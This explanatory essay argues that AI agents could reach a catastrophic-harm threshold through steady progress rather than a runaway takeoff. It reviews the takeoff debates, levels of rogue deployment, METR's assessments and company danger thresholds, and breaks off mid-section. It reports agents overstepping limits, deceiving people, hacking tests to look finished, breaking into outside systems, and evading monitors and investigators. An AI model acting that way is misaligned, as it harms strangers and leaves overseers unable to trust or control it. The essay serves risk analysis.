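# How close AI agents are to doing serious harm on their own, and why steady progress matters without a runaway takeoff

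## The argument and how it differs from a runaway takeoff

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the code, changes a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. A mistake or a bad goal can therefore affect many actions before anyone checks them.

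The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, released or not. Developers add safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) to the models they offer the public to make harmful use harder. Safeguards don't remove the underlying ability, so testers often switch them off to find out what a model can do. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and a determined user can remove its safeguards.

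Some people who study AI risk argue that AI agents are close to being able to do catastrophic harm without human direction, and that ordinary fast progress will be enough to get them there. Critics often confuse this with an older, more dramatic idea, in which an AI rewrites itself into a superintelligence (a system far beyond the best humans in almost every field) within days. The two ideas share a history but rest on different assumptions.

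### The premises

1. There is a level of capability, below superintelligence, at which an agent could do catastrophic harm without human direction. This level is the threshold.
2. Present agents fall short of the threshold by a finite margin, the gap.
3. The capability of agents is rising fast.
4. Defences (laws, security repairs, monitoring, emergency plans) adapt more slowly.
5. So agents may cross the threshold before society is ready for them.

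The threshold concerns ability only. Whether an agent above it would do the harm depends on its goals, its safeguards and the people who set it running. The threshold is below superintelligence because some disasters may not take much more than human ability. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists two ways AI systems might take control of the future from humans. They could do it quickly, perhaps because minds only slightly better than ours can reach highly destructive ideas, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources. But Grace is describing systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so setting the threshold lower than that needs separate evidence.

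The argument assumes a finite gap that agents can close through the kind of progress they are already making. If catastrophic harm requires an ability that present methods do not produce at all, then rising scores on other tasks are weak evidence of when agents will have it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain the slowness of defences as an asymmetry. When technology speeds up and people do not, the effect is the same as slowing the people down. They ask the reader to picture the technical change of the last hundred years arriving on schedule while every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a real example from the United States, where a key regulatory meeting on the first Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require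 fifteen days' public notice. They expect a century of progress in under a decade, which is much faster than this argument assumes, but a smaller asymmetry exists at lower speeds too.

Not everyone accepts this argument. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, the economist Robin Hanson said he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act, and doubted that much had to be coordinated in advance. If he is right, work on defences can start after those signs appear and still finish in time.

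### Four claims that people run together

"Takeoff" is the usual word for AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People arguing about it often mix up claims about the shape, speed, cause and limits of progress.

| Claim | What it says | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Capability jumps far above what the earlier trend predicted | Some small addition, such as one new idea or a sudden supply of computing power, brings a very large gain |
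| Fast takeoff | AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence in a very short time | Capability climbs steeply, and slow things in the outside world (experiments, factories, permits) do not hold it back |
| Unbounded takeoff, or intelligence explosion | Self-reinforcing progress keeps accelerating, with no limit near human level | AI can do AI research, each gain helps the next by more than diminishing returns take away, and the ceiling is very high |
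| Steady fast progress | Capability keeps rising at about its recent rate | Whatever drives progress now lasts until the gap closes |

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, or sudden jump, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) The group was not convinced by any argument it had seen for a large jump in AI, but it considered the question open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

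Some of these claims can be true without the others. A field could make a jump worth ten years of progress and then return to its old pace. Progress could also be smooth but very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. And fast progress could level off a little above human ability instead of continuing without limit.

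Only steady fast progress appears among the premises. A little arithmetic shows why it is enough. Suppose the gap amounts to *n* doublings of some measure of capability, and each doubling takes *d* months. Agents then reach the threshold after *n* × *d* months. If defences need *D* months, agents get there first whenever

*n* × *d* < *D*.

As a hypothetical example, four doublings at six months each take two years, so a defence that takes three years to build would arrive a year late. Here *d* stays constant and *n* falls by one at a time. A discontinuity would remove several doublings at once, and AI that speeds up AI research would shorten each of them. Either would make the defenders' position worse, but the inequality doesn't depend on either. The trend only has to last *n* × *d* months.

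The same calculation shows where the argument could be wrong. Progress may stall early. The gap may be much wider than it looks, or may not be measurable in doublings. Defences may be quick to put in place. The objection that an intelligence explosion is science fiction doesn't address any of these possibilities.

### Good's machine and the debate of 2008

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry about self-improvement to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In his best-known statement of the idea, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could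 design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that shorter quotations leave out.

The argument has a large gap. Even if a machine can design a better one, we would still not know how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next step would be harder than the last. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own capabilities.

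Yudkowsky argues that throughout history science has built on science while the human brain has stayed the same, and that an AI able to rewrite its own design would remove that fixed part. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares the difference to investing. A constant investment gives returns that grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor reinvests the returns, growth depends on the amount already there, *dy/dt* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either peter out or explode, since a gentle middle course would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader commented below the post that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast until somebody estimates it. The reader was right about the equation, but Yudkowsky had disclaimed quantitative prediction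 and also relied on other arguments, some of which don't involve an AI rewriting itself. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different achievements, which might mean that general intelligence arrives when some last component falls into place. Or an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and gain thousands of times more hardware. These arguments for a discontinuity could hold even if self-improvement soon stopped producing gains.

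Hanson answered with economic history. Dozens of things speed each other up at once, and the result is usually plain exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with self-improving tools could race ahead of everyone else, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a wide community of builders and users. Hanson also estimated that an AI would need roughly sixty doublings of its capability to grow from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, as Yudkowsky proposed.

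Yudkowsky's reply did not defend a one-week timescale. He allowed some number of years to bring an AI up to the critical point, and in a later post in the debate he granted that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Even for the best-known believer in an explosion, then, the danger never depended on its being over in days. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson's gradual scenario also involved rapid change, with the world economy doubling every month. Much of their disagreement was about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. The argument from steady progress doesn't depend on the answer, because its premises would hold just as well if several developers reached the threshold within months of each other.

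### Krakovna's case without an explosion

*Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) is the clearest early statement that the danger does not depend on one. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, was answering sceptics who argued that an explosion sounds like science fiction, so there is little to worry about. Krakovna thought an explosion was relatively likely, but would have expected general AI to pose an existential risk even knowing for certain that one was impossible.

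The essay gives six reasons. One is that researchers, companies and governments all gain from building the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can, and nothing suggests that the physical limits on intelligence lie at the human level. Another is that a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, after which it would be difficult or impossible to shut down, and that many researchers would be tempted to skip precautions that got in their way. Both reasons support the premises directly, and neither involves an AI that improves itself.

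Krakovna's other four reasons explain why an AI might act against human wishes. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Systems also do what their designers asked for rather than what they meant. For example, when researchers set an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, it instead built a crude radio that picked up the right signal from nearby computers. Human values are hard to write down in code. Even a system that understood those values perfectly would not necessarily adopt them, just as people who understand why a taste for sugar evolved still eat sugar when it doesn't serve that purpose.

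The arguments about containment and the incentives to build AI have held up better than those about motive, to which Grace raises fair objections. Grace doubts that useful systems must pursue goals in the single-minded way that makes resource-gathering dangerous, because many could do their work well without it. On values, Grace points out that a person drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, while a program trained on photographs almost never does. Systems that learn from examples may therefore make smaller errors than systems that follow a hand-written list. These objections don't affect the arguments about containment and incentives, and they are less reassuring about an agent whose owner wants it to do damage. Krakovna raised that case too, warning that bad actors or zealous researchers could let AI go too far even if everyone else kept control of its rate of improvement.

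The essay ends with Krakovna's argument that universities and governments respond slowly to change, and might not keep up with an AI that reaches human level or beyond over months or even years. Krakovna was replying to people who believe that without an intelligence explosion, AI will improve slowly enough for humans to stay in charge. This reply is the fourth premise of the argument, made ten years before MacAskill and Moorhouse.

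Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson in a later post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. In Hanson's view, every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, and preventing the same with machines seemed very hard and "not obviously worth solving". The disagreement is partly about values and partly about what gradual change looks like. Handing the world to successors over decades is very different from an agent disabling a power grid before anyone has prepared for it.

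### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the essay "Takeoff Speeds", and much of the later discussion adopted its definition of a slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes the definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling likewise comes before a two-year one.

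"Slow" is a misleading word for this. An economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means 100%. Much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example in which AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI grows from about one-eightieth of human output to matching it, so world output roughly doubles, or more than doubles if human output also grows. This counts as a slow takeoff, but people living through it would see AI go from a tiny share of the economy to most of it in five years.

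Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that one will already transform the world. Slow takeoff therefore means that AI has large effects sooner, well before superintelligence. This fits the first premise closely, because if weaker systems have nearly the same power to change things, some of them may have nearly the same power to do harm.

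In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the essay's inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting, so a small gain in ability could bring a sudden change in behaviour. He expected world output to stay on trend until everything ended abruptly.

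This dispute matters less than it seems to for the argument from steady progress, because steady progress could carry agents over the threshold on either view. Christiano thinks the effects of AI grow along with its ability and come early, so systems short of superintelligence could do great harm. Yudkowsky thinks a small step in ability can have sudden consequences, and a threshold is where that would happen. His point about output is useful even to people who reject the rest of his view. Economic statistics reflect how widely firms have adopted a technology, which depends on regulation and habit as well as on what the technology can do. An agent could cross the threshold in a year of ordinary growth, so normal output figures are weak evidence that agents are still far from it. Whether gradual progress is safer than a jump is a separate question that depends on what people do with the extra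 time.

### The order of the judgement

The inequality sets the order of the analysis. The first step is to define the threshold, because "catastrophic harm" covers a wide range and nobody can estimate the distance to an undefined point. The second is to assess present agents: the length of task they can finish, how well they break into networks or copy themselves in tests, and what they have already done outside tests. The test results need correcting before anyone relies on them, since a test can overstate an agent's ability by leaving out the people who would try to stop it, or understate it by giving the agent too little time or poor tools. The rate of improvement is then used to convert the remaining gap into a length of time, which must be compared with the time defences take. The last step is to adjust the estimate for AI that speeds up AI research, though the estimate doesn't depend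 on it.

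## Deciding what counts as a dangerous autonomous agent

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the internet connected and the safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It has already reached the threshold if that means causing unauthorised harm to strangers, but it may be far short if the threshold is being able to take control of a government. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about the number of doublings left because they have different harms in mind.

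### Four levels of harm

| Level | What happens | What agents need that the level before does not require |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised harm | In the course of a task, an agent harms people or systems it had no permission to touch | Access to real systems, and enough skill to get past ordinary obstacles |
| 2. Rogue deployment | A set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission | Computing power, the logins or money to get it, and the ability to start copies that routine checks miss |
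| 3. Robust deployment | People investigate seriously, and still fail to find the agents or shut them down | Persistence after losing machines or accounts, coordination between copies, and a good idea of what the investigators will do next |
| 4. Mass harm or control | The agents kill or injure people on a large scale, do enormous economic damage, or take control of institutions | Long-range planning, and access to critical infrastructure, weapons or powerful people |

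Level 4 is the "catastrophic harm" in the argument's premises, so we need to say how much harm that means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on when models need extra protection, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and reserves "catastrophic" for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which is a much higher bar. OpenAI's figure is more useful here because people could check whether an event reached it. With that figure, level 4 covers two tasks of different difficulty. A single computer attack might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in a few days, whereas an agent that takes control of an institution has to keep it while people try to take it back.

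To get from level 1 to level 2, agents mostly need to find somewhere to run. Inside an AI company this may be easy, since the chips and the model are already there and the agents already have logins. Outside, they would have to buy or steal computing power and obtain a copy of the model. Level 3 is difficult in another way, because the agents face opponents who adapt. Unlike a program that can retry a failed test, a rogue agent that makes one careless mistake may expose the others.

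An agent could do serious harm without reaching the levels in order. A fast attack could cause mass harm before any investigation began, so the agents behind it would not need to survive one. An agent could also do lasting damage while its owners still trusted it, for example by tampering with the training of the next model, and there would be no rogue deployment to find. So evidence that agents cannot yet hide from investigators is reassuring about takeovers that need months of preparation, but much less so about these two routes.

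### METR's assessment of the middle levels

The most direct evidence on levels 2 and 3 is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. From 16 February to 16 March, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Testing only public models would miss any stronger ones that a company had not released.

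METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment and how hard it would be to get rid of one. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

Means are the harmful actions an agent is able to take. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. These abilities separate a robust deployment from a small one, so a high score on programming tasks is weak evidence about level 3.

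METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent might start unapproved copies of itself just to get a job done, but it would then have little reason to keep them running for months.

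An agent's opportunity to do harm depends on the safeguards around it. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which gave anyone reading that reasoning a good chance of spotting a harmful plan. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Judged by what they could have done, agents in early 2026 were plausibly at level 2 of the four levels and short of level 3. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, and tentatively planned to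 repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR acknowledges the limits of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise the information they supplied, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to the conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commenting below the summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, and METR stands by its conclusions.

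These pressures would tend to make the report milder. METR found small rogue deployments plausible despite them, so that finding is more reliable than the report's reassuring conclusion. The reassuring conclusion is also more dated than it looks, because companies have built much stronger models since March.

The later evidence on level 3 is thinner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still begins its case for safety with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic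 could also veto publication, although it made no redactions.

### What the companies treat as a threshold

AI companies use their own definitions of dangerous capability to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The table compares the definitions most relevant to autonomous agents in the current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
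|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Critical level: without human help, develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | No threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Acting against human control | Under research, with no threshold | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
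| AI research | Critical level: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |
| Self-replication | Under research, with no threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

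None of these thresholds matches one of the four levels exactly. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack describes an ability that could lead directly to mass harm. Google DeepMind's definition of stealth refers to getting around "basic oversight mechanisms". An agent would need that ability for a rogue deployment, but it would not be enough to get the agent through a serious investigation. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers the trusted insider, and applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Because this threshold depends partly on how a company uses a model, the company could cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

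Companies also deliberately set their thresholds some way ahead of the harm, as early warnings. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That is a much lower standard than showing that the model has the capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes crossing a warning threshold from posing a serious danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

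AI companies judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the leadership can reject. Outsiders may disagree with the company's judgment. After OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face on their own in July, safety experts said the models might have entered OpenAI's most dangerous category (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

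Companies also differ in what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar promise to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

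### What happened to autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is an agent's ability to copy itself, obtain the resources to keep running and resist shutdown. It is close to what a robust deployment requires, yet none of the three companies now has a threshold for it. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists autonomy as one of the four risk areas in the May 2024 version. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version as dealing with misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The current version has no autonomy level and mentions a model copying itself out of the company only as one of the things that good security should prevent.

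OpenAI used to track replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it split that category into three. AI self-improvement stayed a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI said its account of how these two abilities would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough to justify tracking them. This reasoning has some merit, because an agent that only copies itself harms few people.

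Specialists disagreed about the change. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the new framework for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought that defending only against moves one can describe in detail was "doomed", especially for autonomy and replication. Thezvi has the better argument, because replication can turn a mistake that people could correct into one they can't, whatever the agent does next.

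OpenAI's definition also excludes agents that replicate by using capabilities covered by another tracked category. An agent that spread by breaking into computers, as Krakovna imagined in 2015, would come under cybersecurity. But the cybersecurity thresholds mostly concern hardened targets, so an agent that spread through thousands of badly protected machines might not meet them. OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for loss of control. It exists to show compliance with new laws, and OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

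### How reliable an agent has to be

A threshold also needs to specify a success rate, because an agent that "could" black out a city might succeed once in a thousand attempts or every time.

Suppose an operation has 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the whole operation succeeds with probability *p*^20, which is 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. The agent has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row at 95% and about 69 at 99%. An improvement of four percentage points, which would hardly show on a short test, therefore gives the agent the same chance of completing operations about five times as long.

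Repetition helps the weaker agent even more. If it makes ten independent attempts at the 20-step operation, each with a 36% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.36)^10 ≈ 99%.

Running the same software ten times is cheap, so on this calculation an agent that usually fails could still be very dangerous.

But the attempts may not be independent. Suppose 36% of networks have a weakness the agent always finds, and the rest have none it can find. The agent still succeeds on 36% of networks, but ten attempts on the same network are no more likely to succeed than one. Repetition helps only when something changes between attempts. An attacker willing to hit any of ten hospitals has a chance of success closer to the 99% that ten independent attempts would give than one who needs a particular hospital, though a blind spot in the model would still affect every attack. Correlation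 can also make things worse, since a flaw in widely used software may let an agent into thousands of networks at once.

A failed attempt can also alert the defenders, so the outcome depends as much on the quality of the defence as on the quality of the agent. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the agent shut out for good, ten attempts succeed 53% of the time, and further attempts add almost nothing. If that chance is 10%, ten attempts succeed 84% of the time.

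The simple formula can also underestimate an agent, because it assumes that any mistake ends the operation. Agents often notice an error and try again. If the agent with 95% reliability per step gets one independent second try at each step, that reliability rises to 99.75% and the whole operation succeeds 95% of the time.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the level of harm. One success in ten tries may be enough for unauthorised harm, and the failures may have no consequences for the agent, but a single failure can end a robust deployment. If investigators have a 1% chance of finding the agents on any given day, the deployment has about a 40% chance of lasting 90 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Starting more copies doesn't help much if finding one of them leads investigators to the others.

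## Measuring how long a task agents can complete

To count doublings, we need a measure of capability that can keep doubling, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100%. People most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of time horizons helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

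### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the set it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system for many hours does, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones.

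METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow time raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

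METR next connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. It adjusts the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts each test task six times independently, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can use. People and software check these attempts for cheating.

Agents usually succeed on most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR summarises the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

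log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*).

*t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The logarithm on the left is natural. *α* is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *β* determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

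When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. When *p* is 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the left side is the natural logarithm of four, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.39/*β*).

As an example, take a hypothetical agent with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
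| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 23% |

Its 50% horizon is 128 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. It also succeeds on nearly a quarter of tasks that take an expert eight and a half hours, so it can sometimes complete tasks much longer than either horizon.

### What a two-hour horizon means

An agent with a two-hour time horizon can complete tasks that take a human expert about two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though many people take it to be how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can also run for days and still fail at a task within its horizon. The time horizon doesn't measure speed, which is a further concern with dangerous agents because one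 that does an expert's week of work in a day gives defenders only a day to notice.

The human experts are also new to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would need longer than somebody who already knew the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. This matters a great deal for predictions about jobs, but less for a break-in at an unfamiliar company, where a human intruder would also be a newcomer.

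An agent with a two-hour horizon consistently succeeds at some two-hour tasks and consistently fails at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR found this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If an agent's runs at a task were independent, with a probability of success that depended only on the task's length, they would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In fact, they did 83% of the time. Repeated attempts at one task are therefore far from independent, which limits how much an agent gains by trying again.

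A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test. METR found horizons growing at similar rates in other fields but differing in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on video understanding, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed. They cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A long horizon in software is good evidence about an agent's ability to hack or run copies of a program, but much weaker evidence about its ability to deceive officials or manage a laboratory.

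### From two seconds to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. METR calculates the 95% interval by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
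| o3 | 2025 | about 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks | – |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from METR's original set of 170 tasks, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) repeats it. METR did not run GPT-2 on the later set, partly because such an old model would have needed a different scaffold. The intervals for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 come from METR's January 2026 release of TH1.1.

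In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction alone lowered its estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete from about 14 and a half hours to about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test was nearly saturated and it was hard to tell strong models apart.

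METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that TH1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why the model's entry includes "at least". Its true horizon may be well above 16 hours, but it may also be shorter than the estimate for Opus 4.6, because the lower end of the interval is below that estimate.

METR needed harder tasks to extend its measurements. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a new suite called TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's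 GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though models still did poorly on work that needs judgement. Faisal took the figure from the news site The Information and gives no success rate or interval for it, so it is rougher than the others in the table.

If a working week is 40 hours, the length of task agents can complete doubled about 16 times from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. No plausible measurement error could cancel that growth. But errors of two or three doublings are quite possible, and they matter much more for estimating the remaining gap than for describing past growth, because the gap may be only a few doublings.

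The table may also understate what the most capable models can do. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model is public, and it doesn't estimate one for every public model. Its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

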